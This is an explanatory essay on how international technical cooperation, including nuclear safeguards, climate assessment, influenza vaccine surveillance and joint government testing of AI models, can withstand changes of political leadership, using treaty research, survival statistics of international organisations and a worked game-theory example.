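# How international technical cooperation can survive changes of political leadership

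## Technical cooperation between governments and why a change of leader threatens it

Technical cooperation between governments is regular joint work by their experts on measurement, inspection, testing, assessment or standards. It produces results that often look dull to outsiders, such as a verified count of the uranium at a power station, an agreed account of what climate research has found, or a common way of testing an AI model. The work depends on skills that take years to build, and the governments that pay for it change more often than that. A new president or prime minister may think the work wastes money, or may have other priorities, and can usually stop it faster than a later government could rebuild it.

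United Nations University (2026) described exit from international organisations as the fashionable strategy, pointing to Britain's departure from the European Union in 2020 and to American announcements of withdrawal from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Cooperation can also fail less visibly, when a body keeps its charter and its members but the working exchange of data, methods, samples, tests and people dwindles. Cooperation is durable if it can keep producing its technical work after a member government's priorities change.

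### Four examples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors visit nuclear facilities, compare the state's records with the material there, and check the agency's own instruments and cameras, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. These measures are called safeguards, and the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

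The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on the climate. According to the IPCC, its 195 member governments elect a Bureau of scientists, which selects authors from experts nominated by governments and observer organisations. Thousands of scientists contribute without pay from the panel.

Scientific exchange is looser, ranging from visits by individual researchers to shared machines. In 2015 the United States signed a renewed agreement with CERN, the European particle physics organisation near Geneva, which then shipped the world's largest liquid-argon neutrino detector to a laboratory outside Chicago. Cole Donovan, who handled high-energy physics projects at the US State Department, describes both events in *What Happens When the Nuts and Bolts of Science Diplomacy Come Loose?* (2025), which appeared in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology*.

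The newest of the four is the testing of advanced AI models by government institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to a network for this purpose that dates from 2024, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a pilot exercise that autumn, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same tests on the same language model so that the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, could see how differences in method altered the results. The experts met weekly and wrote down choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers.

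### The parts of an arrangement

Most arrangements start from a founding document, whose legal form varies. A treaty is a binding agreement between states, though in American law the word covers only agreements that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. An executive agreement also binds the United States internationally, but the president concludes it without that vote. A statement of intent is a published, non-binding declaration that governments mean to cooperate. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) points out that presidents have turned increasingly to executive agreements and non-binding commitments, which are easier to leave.

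Member governments usually steer the work through a governing meeting. In the IPCC this is the plenary, where all members have a seat. The IAEA also has a Board of Governors with 35 member countries, which meets five times a year, according to CNN. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat runs the organisation. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people. The IPCC has a small central secretariat, and national governments host and pay for the units that support its working groups, according to the IPCC's *Structure*.

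Many organisations also use seconded national experts, whom a government lends temporarily while still employing them. Secondment costs the organisation little and brings in people who know current practice in their home country, but the lending government can call them back.

Then there is the budget. Under assessed contributions, members owe payments according to an agreed scale, and a government that withholds its share is in breach of an obligation. A government may stop a voluntary contribution without breaching anything. The IPCC draws on regular payments from its two parent bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, together with voluntary contributions from governments and help in kind. (A parent body is an existing organisation that creates and hosts another one.)

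Few arrangements have all the parts of a formal intergovernmental organisation. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) uses the term "intergovernmental organisation" only for bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It leaves out bodies created by other organisations because states generally join these simply by belonging to the parent, so different forces may affect how they begin and end. Its findings may therefore not apply to the IPCC, which other organisations created, or to bodies built like it.

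### The commitment problem

A government pays immediately to train inspectors or build a common test method, but the benefits come later, some of them under leaders who had no part in the decision and may value the results differently. A leader who signs an agreement cannot make a successor want what it promises. Partner governments know this, and a leader's domestic opponents sometimes remind them of it. While the Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. Myrick uses the episode to show how party conflict weakens an American promise even before it is signed. The Trump administration later withdrew from the deal.

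A small calculation shows why doubt about the future reduces effort in the present. It uses the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other's cooperation, though both do better cooperating than not. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), give the standard version with four payoffs. Suppose that two governments decide, once in each term of office, whether to do their share of a joint testing programme:

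| What the two governments do | Payoff to the partner |
|---|---|
| Both contribute | 3 |
| Neither contributes | 2 |
| The partner takes the other's results and contributes nothing | 4 |
| The partner contributes alone | 1 |

If governments play the game only once, a government does better by shirking. If they play over many terms and shirking ends the cooperation for good, a government that shirks gains 1 in the current term (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later term (2 instead of 3). McGillivray and Smith show that, with these payoffs, cooperation holds only if a government values a benefit in the next term at least half as much as the same benefit today.

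Suppose the other side may change leader at each new term, with the same chance each time that its next government continues the programme. If it does not, the programme ends and both sides' payoffs fall back to 2. Suppose also that the partner values next term's benefits at 80 per cent of today's. The weight it gives to next term's cooperation is then 0.8 multiplied by the chance of continuation. If continuation were certain, that weight would be 0.8, well above the required 0.5. At a 60 per cent chance it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the partner does better to withhold its share now, even though the other side's present leader is keeping every promise. The break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. A partner that must hire people and buy equipment before it knows who will govern next needs a higher chance than this, because it may end up contributing alone, with a payoff of 1.

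Expected turnover does not always do this damage. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) models two governments that bargain over a project before and after an election. If the first deal has no influence on how people vote, the governments agree whenever the project's immediate joint gain is positive, whatever they believe about who will win. But in that model, each period's project can produce enough benefit to cover its costs within the period. That fits a dispute over budget rebates much better than an inspectorate that takes years to train. The commitment problem is worst when costs and benefits are far apart in time, as they often are in technical cooperation.

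Donovan reports in *Issues in Science and Technology* that foreign science officials often cite the American government's inability to commit resources beyond a fiscal year as a reason it is difficult to work with. On the American side, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bold Ambition* (2021) similarly concludes that scientific partnerships need long-term, steady financial and political commitments. These are practitioners' judgements, and for numbers one has to look at treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) compares how often states ratified agreements with a country before and after it left a multilateral treaty. Across 222 such exits, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years, while states outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. The drop is modest, and it measures how states react after a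 commitment is broken, so it doesn't show how much they hold back beforehand. It does suggest that leaving mainly harms relations with fellow members, the partners a technical body needs.

The evidence on whether new leaders break commitments is mixed. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examined bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. The arrival of a leader with a different base of support was associated with early termination in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies. These findings may not apply to technical cooperation, and the data stop before the period that most concerns people now. Myrick argues that polarisation has since weakened the checks that used to keep democracies steady, above all in the United States. A new leader can also improve relations. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the 1991 Gulf War,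 but when King Hussein died in 1999 they quickly offered his son money and trade, although, as McGillivray and Smith note, Jordan's policies hardly changed.

A new government can also harm cooperation without being hostile to it. The American neutrino project needed a customs waiver for each piece of donated foreign equipment, possibly thousands in total, so officials proposed a single law to cover them all. According to Donovan, teams of new political appointees had unrelated priorities and the proposal stalled, although nobody had decided against the project.

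### Four theories of why institutions last

Scholars of international relations have asked why institutions persist when the conditions that produced them change. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni sorts their answers into four groups. These theories deal more with states and organisations than with individual leaders, so applying them to a change of leader requires some extrapolation.

Realists hold that powerful states create institutions to serve their own interests, and that institutions change when power or those interests shift. On this view, a new American president who saw no national advantage in joint testing would let it lapse whatever the charter said, while a new leader in a small member state would hardly matter. Realists allow for some delay, because decisions take effort and governments do not reassess their interests every day.

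Rational institutionalists such as Robert Keohane argue that institutions make agreements easier to reach, chiefly by supplying information. An institution is hard to build, but it becomes more valuable as its users gain expertise and more states adopt its methods. Governments will therefore keep even a mediocre one while its benefits outweigh the burden of maintaining it. On this view, a new leader will complain, demand better terms and usually stay, as Britain's Labour government did after reopening the terms of European Economic Community membership in 1974. The argument suits technical bodies well. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) argues in *What kills international organisations?* that once states have built their trade or air travel around a common standard, abandoning it would harm them all. She does not think this makes such bodies apolitical. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened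 to leave the Universal Postal Union because its rates favoured Chinese traders. The institutionalist argument also implies that a hostile leader is most dangerous to a young arrangement, because few people have yet organised their work around it.

Constructivists argue that habit and legitimacy sustain institutions. Officials who have worked within an institution's rules for long enough come to take them for granted, and departing from routine then needs a justification that following it does not. A new leader inherits these officials and their assumptions, so cooperation should continue unless the leader openly contests the norm behind it. By the same reasoning, replacing the officials would remove much of what protects cooperation.

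According to the organisational theories, a secretariat's staff have aims of their own, including keeping the organisation alive, and they look for new tasks when the original one is finished or out of favour. A secretariat with its own staff and money can therefore be expected to resist an unfriendly government, perhaps by shifting its work towards something the new leader likes. If an arrangement is just national officials meeting a few times a year, nobody's job depends on defending it.

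All of these scholars except the realists expect institutions to be durable, and formal organisations with staff to be more durable than informal ones. Yet more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes this mismatch largely to researchers having studied long-lived bodies such as NATO and paid little attention to comparable ones that dissolved.

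## Deciding what has to survive

Before choosing a legal form or a budget, a designer has to decide what should outlast a change of leader. An organisation's supporters may disagree about this. *To Survive Its Existential Crisis, the U.N. Must Learn From the Past* (Gowan, 2025) describes such a disagreement at the United Nations after American aid cuts. Some Western governments saw a chance to streamline a system that had grown enormously, while many representatives of developing countries feared the collapse of aid to fight poverty and disease. Gowan warned that the two groups might squabble over the remaining money instead of protecting the system.

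It helps to separate five parts of technical cooperation, because each can fail while the others continue. The first is the legal body, meaning the organisation or agreement on paper, which can outlast nearly all of its work. The second is a state's membership, which can end while the body continues. A state can also remain a member but stop sending anyone. The third is the working exchange, which can continue without membership or stop despite it. The fourth is the experts' accumulated knowledge, much of which never reaches a manual, such as which laboratory's readings tend to run high. This knowledge lasts for a while after an exchange stops but is lost when the experts leave. The fifth is the use of the results by regulators, ministries or companies, who can ignore excellent work or rely on work that their own government no longer helps to produce.

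### Influenza cooperation after the American withdrawal order

Influenza viruses change constantly, so manufacturers have to keep updating the vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, runs the surveillance network that supplies the evidence for these updates. The network gathers samples from patients in more than 130 countries and sends them to seven larger laboratories, called collaborating centres, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). One of the seven belongs to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Twice a year, WHO invites experts from these centres and from regulators' laboratories to recommend viruses for the next season's vaccine. Regulators and companies use the recommendations to develop, produce and license the vaccine (WHO, 2026).

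The experts base their choice on comparisons between laboratories' samples. Scientists infect ferrets with a vaccine virus, collect the antibodies and measure how well these recognise the viruses now infecting people. A higher score means that the antibodies still work when more diluted. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) includes results for six recent samples of a variant called subclade K, from Australia, Sri Lanka, Cambodia, New Caledonia and Nepal. Antibodies against a virus used in the 2025–26 vaccine scored 40 or less on all six, while those against a newer virus from Darwin scored between 320 and 1,280. *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that subclade K appeared too late for the 2025–26 vaccine, which was therefore a poor match. A country outside this exchange would have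 to judge such variants using only samples from its own patients.

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO in January 2025. A month later, the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in *Risks of Worsening Flu Season After Trump Pulls U.S. Out of WHO* that the network strengthened American preparation for seasonal and pandemic flu. That same week, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still took part in WHO's flu vaccine meeting, according to ASCP's *CDC, FDA Participate In WHO Meeting To Discuss Flu Vaccines* (2025), a pathology society's summary of a Reuters report. In September, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) included a virus named for Missouri and the year 2025, which suggests American viruses were still reaching the network after the order.

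The US withdrawal from WHO took formal effect in January 2026, as The Hill's *US participating in influenza vaccine meeting* (2026) reported. The next meeting was weeks away in Istanbul, and at first nobody outside the administration knew whether American scientists would attend, but they joined by video. The US health department told NPR that they would provide expertise, share surveillance data and join the scientific discussion, and that this did not change the American position on withdrawing. WHO listed nine formal advisers for the meeting, including Rebecca Kondor for the centre in Atlanta and Richard Webby for one in Memphis, alongside scientists from Russia and China. It also continued to direct laboratories to the CDC for reference viruses and to the FDA for testing materials. The new recommendation included a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed.

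The September 2026 recommendation also includes that Pennsylvania virus, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. This is weaker evidence of continuing exchange, because the September list is the same as February's.

The legal body therefore survived, American membership ended, and the working exchange of virus samples continued with some damage. WHO pays to ship samples, and shipments fell in 2025 when American money stopped. Other high-income countries then paid to send their own samples, which let WHO spend its funds on shipments from poorer countries. The number of viruses shared eventually rose, but Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's centre for emerging infectious diseases until 2025, told NPR that the increase did not mean things were back to normal.

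American experts also kept contributing their expertise, but probably with less influence. CDC scientists used to have a lot of sway in these meetings, and Jernigan thinks personal interaction matters even when the data are good. He worried that the other experts would have little reason to pick a virus that represented American infections if the Americans attended only by video. His fear didn't come true in February 2026, but one meeting is too little to judge by.

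After the withdrawal order, FDA background papers still gave American regulators WHO's recommendation for the 2025–26 season. But in September 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that the CDC's advice to doctors and the public on vaccines had stalled. The FDA had just approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults. American scientists were still helping to choose the viruses, but another part of the same health department had stopped telling people how to use the vaccines.

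Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, told NPR that the exchange survived because a government has no other way to protect its population from flu. If that is right, influenza is an easy case. Each government needs the others' samples every year and sees the benefit within months, whereas the benefits of an inspectorate or a programme of AI tests may take years to appear. American participation also depends on the administration, which gave permission for the February meeting a few weeks in advance and could refuse next time.

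### How a new leader can weaken the work

Governments rarely leave international organisations formally, though formal exit attracts the most attention. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. They often use these threats to bargain. President Trump's threat to leave the Universal Postal Union, for instance, won the United States lower costs, and he dropped it before the waiting period ended.

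The same research finds no systematic link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist government. The better predictors are a state's dissatisfaction with the organisation, policy preferences that have moved away from those of other members, and declining power relative to them. A designer who watches only for exit will in any case miss most of the ways in which a leader can do harm:

| What the leader does | What suffers first | Early sign |
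|---|---|---|
| Leaves formally | Membership and influence | The government is increasingly isolated in votes, or gives formal notice |
| Stops the money | Working exchange | Late or partial payments; fewer samples shipped or tests run |
| Bars officials from meetings | Working exchange and influence | Slow travel approval; junior delegates or video attendance |
| Changes the mandate or name | Use of the results, later the work itself | A rewritten charter; old topics missing from the agenda |
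| Lets staff go or drives them out | Accumulated knowledge | Senior resignations; posts left vacant or with temporary heads |
| Restricts information | Working exchange | Late or less detailed data; new approvals before sharing |

Most of these signs are inferred from how each measure works and have not been tested as predictors, so they are only reasons to look more closely. Some have innocent explanations. Delegates may join by video to save money, and a new minister may review travel for a month and then approve all of it. The signs mean more when several appear together, or when one persists after officials have had time to correct it.

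A changed mandate is perhaps the easiest measure to miss, since the organisation goes on meeting. In a domestic example from the summer of 2026, the US health department rewrote the charter of its National Vaccine Advisory Committee. According to CIDRAP's *After revising charter, HHS seeks nominees for its National Vaccine Advisory Committee*, the new text urges members to consider "alternatives" to vaccination such as a healthy lifestyle. The committee kept its name and legal existence, so an outsider who checked only whether it still existed would have missed the change.

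The order in which things fail also matters. In the influenza case, funding stopped and shipments fell in 2025, while the United States was still formally a member. Anyone who had waited for the formal exit before looking for other funds would have been months late.

### Whether new leaders change policy

Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that foreign policy is most likely to shift when a new leader relies on different groups in society from the predecessor. A prime minister who takes over from a colleague in the same party usually keeps the same supporters, so policy should change little. A new leader backed by other groups has reason to serve other interests. They tested the idea on states' votes in the UN General Assembly.

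*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the test to military alliances, economic sanctions and trade. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) explains the design, which uses data on countries with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. For each change of leader, the researchers asked whether the new leader had different supporters, and whether the country then ended alliances or sanctions, voted differently from the year before, or changed its imports from particular partners. Leeds and Mattes chose these policies because they differ in how much they divide the public, how far the leader alone controls them, and whether international law constrains them.

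New supporters brought more policy change in all four areas, though for sanctions the pattern appears only when the researchers leave out the United States, which is a very stable user of them. The effect is hardly uniform if one country can hide it, so the study is more useful to a designer for judging what raises the risk of policy change than for forecasting what will follow any one election. Democracies were at least as steady as other states, and often steadier, except in trade.

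Mattes gives two reasons for this steadiness. A democratic leader needs a large coalition, so successive leaders tend to share some supporters and have less reason to change course. Those who still want to change course must get past legislatures, courts and officials. Congress stopped President Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia in his first term, and in the Philippines, officials used to the American alliance helped to frustrate President Duterte's turn towards China.

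International pressures, such as a state's security environment or its economic dependence, may also limit what a new leader can do, and many scholars expect them to outweigh a change of leadership at home. But *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency* reports, in its review of earlier studies, that domestic changes still matter after researchers control for international factors.

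None of this work measured technical cooperation directly. UN voting is probably the closest of the four policies, since few voters care about it and the executive decides alone. Low public interest means that no large group demands an end to a technical programme, but none will defend it either. A joint testing project that rests on an agency's budget and a letter between officials may also never come before a legislature or a court, which would remove two of the constraints that Mattes describes. Only the bureaucracy would then remain, and a leader can replace many of the people in it.

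The withdrawals that the American government announced in January 2026 fit this pattern. It said it would leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful were among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think this may reflect resistance from the State Department and other agencies that value a formal voice. If so, formal organisations had defenders inside the government that many of the other bodies lacked.

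Polarisation could weaken the historical pattern. Mattes worries most about politics in which each side sets out to undo whatever the other has done, whether or not its own supporters benefit. Myrick has some evidence that voters would tolerate this. Before the 2024 election she asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to an imaginary foreign crisis. Respondents tended to approve when the president came from their own party and to disapprove of the same response from the other party's president. A leader who drops a predecessor's project may therefore lose little support from their own voters, even if the project served those voters well. This gives designers a reason to keep technical work from becoming one president's personal achievement.

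### The democratic objection

Durability can conflict with elected leaders' strong claim to be able to undo what their predecessors arranged, since voters change policy by changing governments. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* acknowledges that making leaders easier to replace improves accountability but may also make long-term promises less credible.

Suppose a party wins an election after promising to stop sharing certain test results with foreign governments. If the previous government has made that impossible, voters cannot change the policy by changing their leaders. The experts who keep the exchange running were not elected. The earlier leader had no better mandate than the new one, and in the United States may have made the commitment without a Senate vote. Circumstances also change, and even Mattes, who values stability, accepts that a shock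 such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine can require a new policy. She objects to capricious changes, but people will disagree about which changes are capricious.

This objection is decisive against a design that tries to make departure impossible, but much weaker against one that makes departure slow, public or dependent on several institutions, because a new leader is only one part of an elected government. When South Africa's government planned to leave the International Criminal Court, a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the plan failed. The ruling only prevented the executive from acting alone, and South African voters lost nothing by it because they elect the parliament too.

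Notice periods are the most common way to slow a departure. Most international organisations require a wait of six months to a year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who advise the remaining members not to treat an announcement as final. The wait gives a government time to discover what it would lose and its partners time to offer reforms. It limits voters' choice only slightly, because a president with a four-year term can give notice on the first day and still govern for three years after leaving. If the notice period were five years, no such president could complete a withdrawal within one term, and the democratic objection would fully apply.

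Notice periods usually protect membership, but the work may need protection more. The United States remained a member of WHO for about a year after the withdrawal order, but the money for sample shipments stopped during that time. A notice period that also covered payments, data and the loan of staff would do more for technical work, though governments would find it harder to accept.

About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later return, so a future electorate can reverse an exit. But technical skills may be lost in the meantime. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, in the 1980s and came back in 2003. Few expert teams would still exist after an absence that long.

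Review dates answer the objection more directly, because they give each new government a regular occasion to ask for changes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend periodic reviews among all members instead of separate responses to each member's demands. This should help when a government dislikes how an organisation works but still wants what it produces. It does little when the government wants the work to end, and may even give opponents a date to organise around. Much depends on what happens if the members cannot agree. A review is a chance to amend the work if it continues by default, but if it lapses unless everyone renews it, as under an agreement of finite duration, one reluctant government can end it by not renewing it.

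The most promising response is to protect methods and data while leaving policy to each government. Influenza cooperation already works this way. WHO's experts recommend which viruses a vaccine should contain, but national or regional authorities approve its composition, and national health authorities advise on its use. That division probably made it easier for the Trump administration to keep sending scientists, since they could share data without committing the government to anything. A new government loses very little freedom by keeping such an arrangement, and the government after it inherits a working exchange.

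Method and policy cannot always be separated cleanly. Experts who decide which dangers to test for have already judged what matters, and a new government may reasonably want a say in that. Some leaders will also object to the data themselves, because published findings can make their policies harder to defend. This reply also deliberately leaves out the last of the five things. It keeps the measurements going but cannot make anyone act on them, as the stalled American vaccine advice shows. That may be acceptable for an arrangement meant to inform governments. If safety depends on all members acting on a result, for instance by stopping a dangerous activity, the design also has to protect the obligation to act, and the democratic objection is strongest in that case.

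## Estimating the odds from the record of past organisations

Once designers know what they want to preserve, they can check how often comparable bodies have lasted. The best records cover formal intergovernmental organisations, but most show only whether the organisation survived, which matters less to a designer than whether its work continued. The main statistical studies of why organisations end also leave out changes of leader, so readers have to estimate the effect of a hostile new government from general odds of survival.

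### How often organisations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tracked 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 39 per cent of them (218) had ended, at a mean age of 23 years. About a fifth of these lasted less than 10 years, and about half lasted less than 20.

The 23-year average leaves out the 343 organisations that still existed, so it does not give the life expectancy of a new organisation. Of the 24 organisations that date from before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015. Survival analysis is a statistical method that includes existing organisations by treating each as having lasted at least until the data stop. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied it to a sample of 150 organisations and found a median survival of about 65 years.

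Both studies found that the risk was highest in an organisation's first two or three decades. Older bodies may be safer because more people have come to depend on them, as institutionalist theory predicts. But weak organisations also tend to fail early, so the survivors would be stronger on average even if age itself gave no protection.

Of the 218 organisations that ended, governments replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other bodies. Another 48 faded away, which the dataset defines as showing no activity for more than ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. In nearly half the cases, a successor or another body could therefore take on some of the work.

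Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, looked more closely at 26 major organisations that had ended. Other institutions took over all the functions and assets of nine and some from another 12, and only five disappeared entirely. But ending and replacement can be hard to tell apart, and two leading datasets classify a fifth of ended organisations differently. One lists the League of Nations as replaced by the United Nations, while the other lists it as dead. Work can also lapse before a replacement takes over. Both datasets class the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome as replaced by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, although the institute effectively stopped operating in 1939 and governments set up its successor in 1943.

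For someone worried about the next election, the yearly risk that an organisation will end is more useful than the total. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, counted 136 endings among 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, treating replaced and merged bodies as survivors. That is about 0.7 per cent of organisations a year, which gives an average organisation a slightly under 3 per cent chance of ending during a four-year presidency. Formal death is therefore rare during one leader's term, and a designer has more reason to worry about what happens to the work inside a body that survives.

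### Technical work and large memberships

Survival studies usually report their results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is one group's risk of ending at any given moment divided by a comparison group's, so a ratio of 0.5 means half the risk. Researchers often report a coefficient instead. The hazard ratio is then *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that coefficient, written exp(coefficient). A negative coefficient means a ratio below 1, and so a lower risk.

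Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that technical and scientific organisations had about a 40 per cent lower risk of ending than economic organisations, with region, scope and membership held constant (coefficient −0.507; exp(−0.507) ≈ 0.60). When she counted replaced and merged bodies as survivors, the risk was about 53 per cent lower (coefficient −0.754; exp(−0.754) ≈ 0.47). The larger difference fits her finding that technical organisations are more likely than others to end by succession or merger. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas later obtained almost the same coefficient, −0.755, but they used her model on much the same organisations, so their result confirms her calculation without adding an independent sample.

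She suggests this is because technical work attracts little political attention and has clear practical benefits. If so, the protection should weaken when a technical subject becomes strategically important. A European conference on standardising railway equipment, founded in 1882, formally survived the First World War. But armies moved by rail, and France and Germany competed for control of the conference. It was practically deadlocked from 1914 and dissolved in 1938.

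The First World War also allows a simpler comparison because it affected a small group of organisations at the same time. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929. Only 2 of the 19 technical bodies ended, compared with 14 of the other 28. Location also mattered, as 9 of 12 European organisations ended but only 4 of 25 with global membership did. The organisations that survived had 14 members on average and those that ended had 7, though the two groups were almost the same age.

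These percentages are rough because there are so few cases, and the traits overlap. Many of the long-term survivors, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, were both technical and global. One technical body that did not survive was a secretariat for standardising drug names. It had nine members and was only 12 years old when the war began. The war cut travel and funding, and the secretariat soon stopped work. Governments resumed the task between the wars, and WHO eventually took it over.

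Across the full two centuries, each extra member was associated with about 3 per cent lower risk, or 27 per cent for ten extra members. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted members at the end of an organisation's life, or in 2015 for survivors, and she warns that successful bodies attract members while failing ones lose them. A designer therefore shouldn't expect recruiting ten indifferent governments to reduce the risk that much. The case for opening membership to all states is also less clear than the wartime figures suggest. Open organisations lasted longer in simple comparisons, but in her full model, which holds region and number of members constant, the coefficients indicate lower risk for restricted ones.

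### The size of the secretariat

Debre and Dijkstra drew their 150 organisations at random within policy fields and regions, then made sure the sample included prominent ones such as the United Nations and NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended without a successor, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another organisation. They classed a secretariat as large if it had more than 50 permanent staff, which was roughly the median. Smaller secretariats mostly organise meetings and provide translation and legal advice, whereas larger ones usually have divisions that help make and carry out policy.

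Organisations with large secretariats had a much lower risk of ending without a successor. The coefficient for staff size was −2.31 when it was the only design feature in the model, and between −1.46 and −2.32 in models that included the others.

These numbers are easier to grasp as chances of survival. If one group's risk at every moment is a fixed multiple of another's (the hazard ratio), its chance of surviving any given period is the other group's chance raised to the power of that ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of organisations with small secretariats last fifty years. A coefficient of −2.31 gives a hazard ratio of exp(−2.31), or about 0.10. Since 0.60 to the power of 0.10 is about 0.95, about 95 per cent of organisations with large secretariats would last as long. With a coefficient of −1.46, the ratio is 0.23 and the share is 89 per cent.

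| Design features in the model | Coefficient for large staff | Hazard ratio | Fifty-year survival, if 60% for small staff | Range from the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff size only | −2.31 | 0.10 | 95% | 79–99% |
| All, 1815–2014 | −1.46 | 0.23 | 89% | 67–97% |
| All, 1945–2014 | −2.22 | 0.11 | 95% | 74–99% |
| All, with each flexibility clause entered separately, 1945–2014 | −2.32 | 0.10 | 95% | 73–99% |

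The ranges in the last column are wide because only 36 organisations in the sample ended in this way. Every range lies above 60 per cent, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

The study's measure of staff size may also exaggerate the effect. Exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had ended or been replaced. The study classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff. If some of the defunct organisations were in fact large, this would make small secretariats look riskier than they are. The data also contain only two categories, split at 50 employees, so they cannot show whether the risk changes sharply at that point.

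Four organisations with large secretariats did end. The League of Nations ended after the Second World War, the Rhineland Commission after German rearmament, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, after the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is a more useful warning for technical bodies because it ended without any such upheaval. Its field was changing quickly, and UNESCO was competing with it.

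Debre and Dijkstra expected flexible founding documents to help too, since clauses on withdrawal and amendment exist to cope with surprises. They found no general effect. This is a weak test, because about three-quarters of organisations have such clauses and there is little variation to compare. (Flexibility may work differently in treaties that have no organisation attached.)

Majority voting was a partial exception. It was associated with a higher risk of an organisation ending in its early years and a lower risk later, and the published coefficients imply that the two effects cancel out after about 13 years. One proposed explanation is that voting coalitions need time to settle. A new technical body that expects a hostile government within its first decade therefore has reason to be cautious about majority voting, but this conclusion is tentative because only 12 of the 60 organisations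 that used it had ended.

### Whether staff protect an organisation or show that governments value it

Governments may give more staff to organisations they already value. Those organisations would then last longer even if the staff did nothing to protect them.

A made-up example shows how large this distortion could be. Governments value 100 organisations, of which 90 survive for fifty years, and do not value another 100, of which 40 survive. The size of the secretariat makes no difference to survival in either group, but governments give large secretariats to 80 of the valued organisations and only 20 of the others. Of the 100 organisations with large secretariats, 80 survive (72 valued and 8 not). Of the 100 with small ones, 50 survive (18 valued and 32 not). A researcher who could not tell which organisations governments valued would calculate a hazard ratio of about 0.32 and might conclude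 that large secretariats cut the risk of closure by two-thirds.

Debre and Dijkstra accept that strong organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them, and they claim only a relationship, leaving the cause to further research. Some of their evidence counts against one version of the problem, in which organisations look small because they shed staff before dying. In older yearbooks, they found that few organisations had moved between the two size categories and only two had shrunk. Staff size also does not simply follow the number of members. A Latin American body for plant and animal health had eight founding states and 300 staff, while the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports had 42 members and 13 staff. Neither check rules out the possibility that founders gave large staffs to the work they cared about most.

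A better test would use changes in staffing unrelated to how much governments wanted the work. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, comes closer by looking at where secretariats are. Caribbean governments put the headquarters of their trade organisation, CARICOM, in Georgetown to acknowledge the Guyanese prime minister's role in founding it. Guyana was then fairly prosperous by regional standards, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the Western Hemisphere, with a high rate of violent crime in the capital. A 2012 review found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. Young staff left quickly, and many of the committed senior people were past retirement age. The founders had not planned any of this, so the case supports the idea that staffing has effects of its own. But a country's decline can also hurt an organisation it hosts in other ways.

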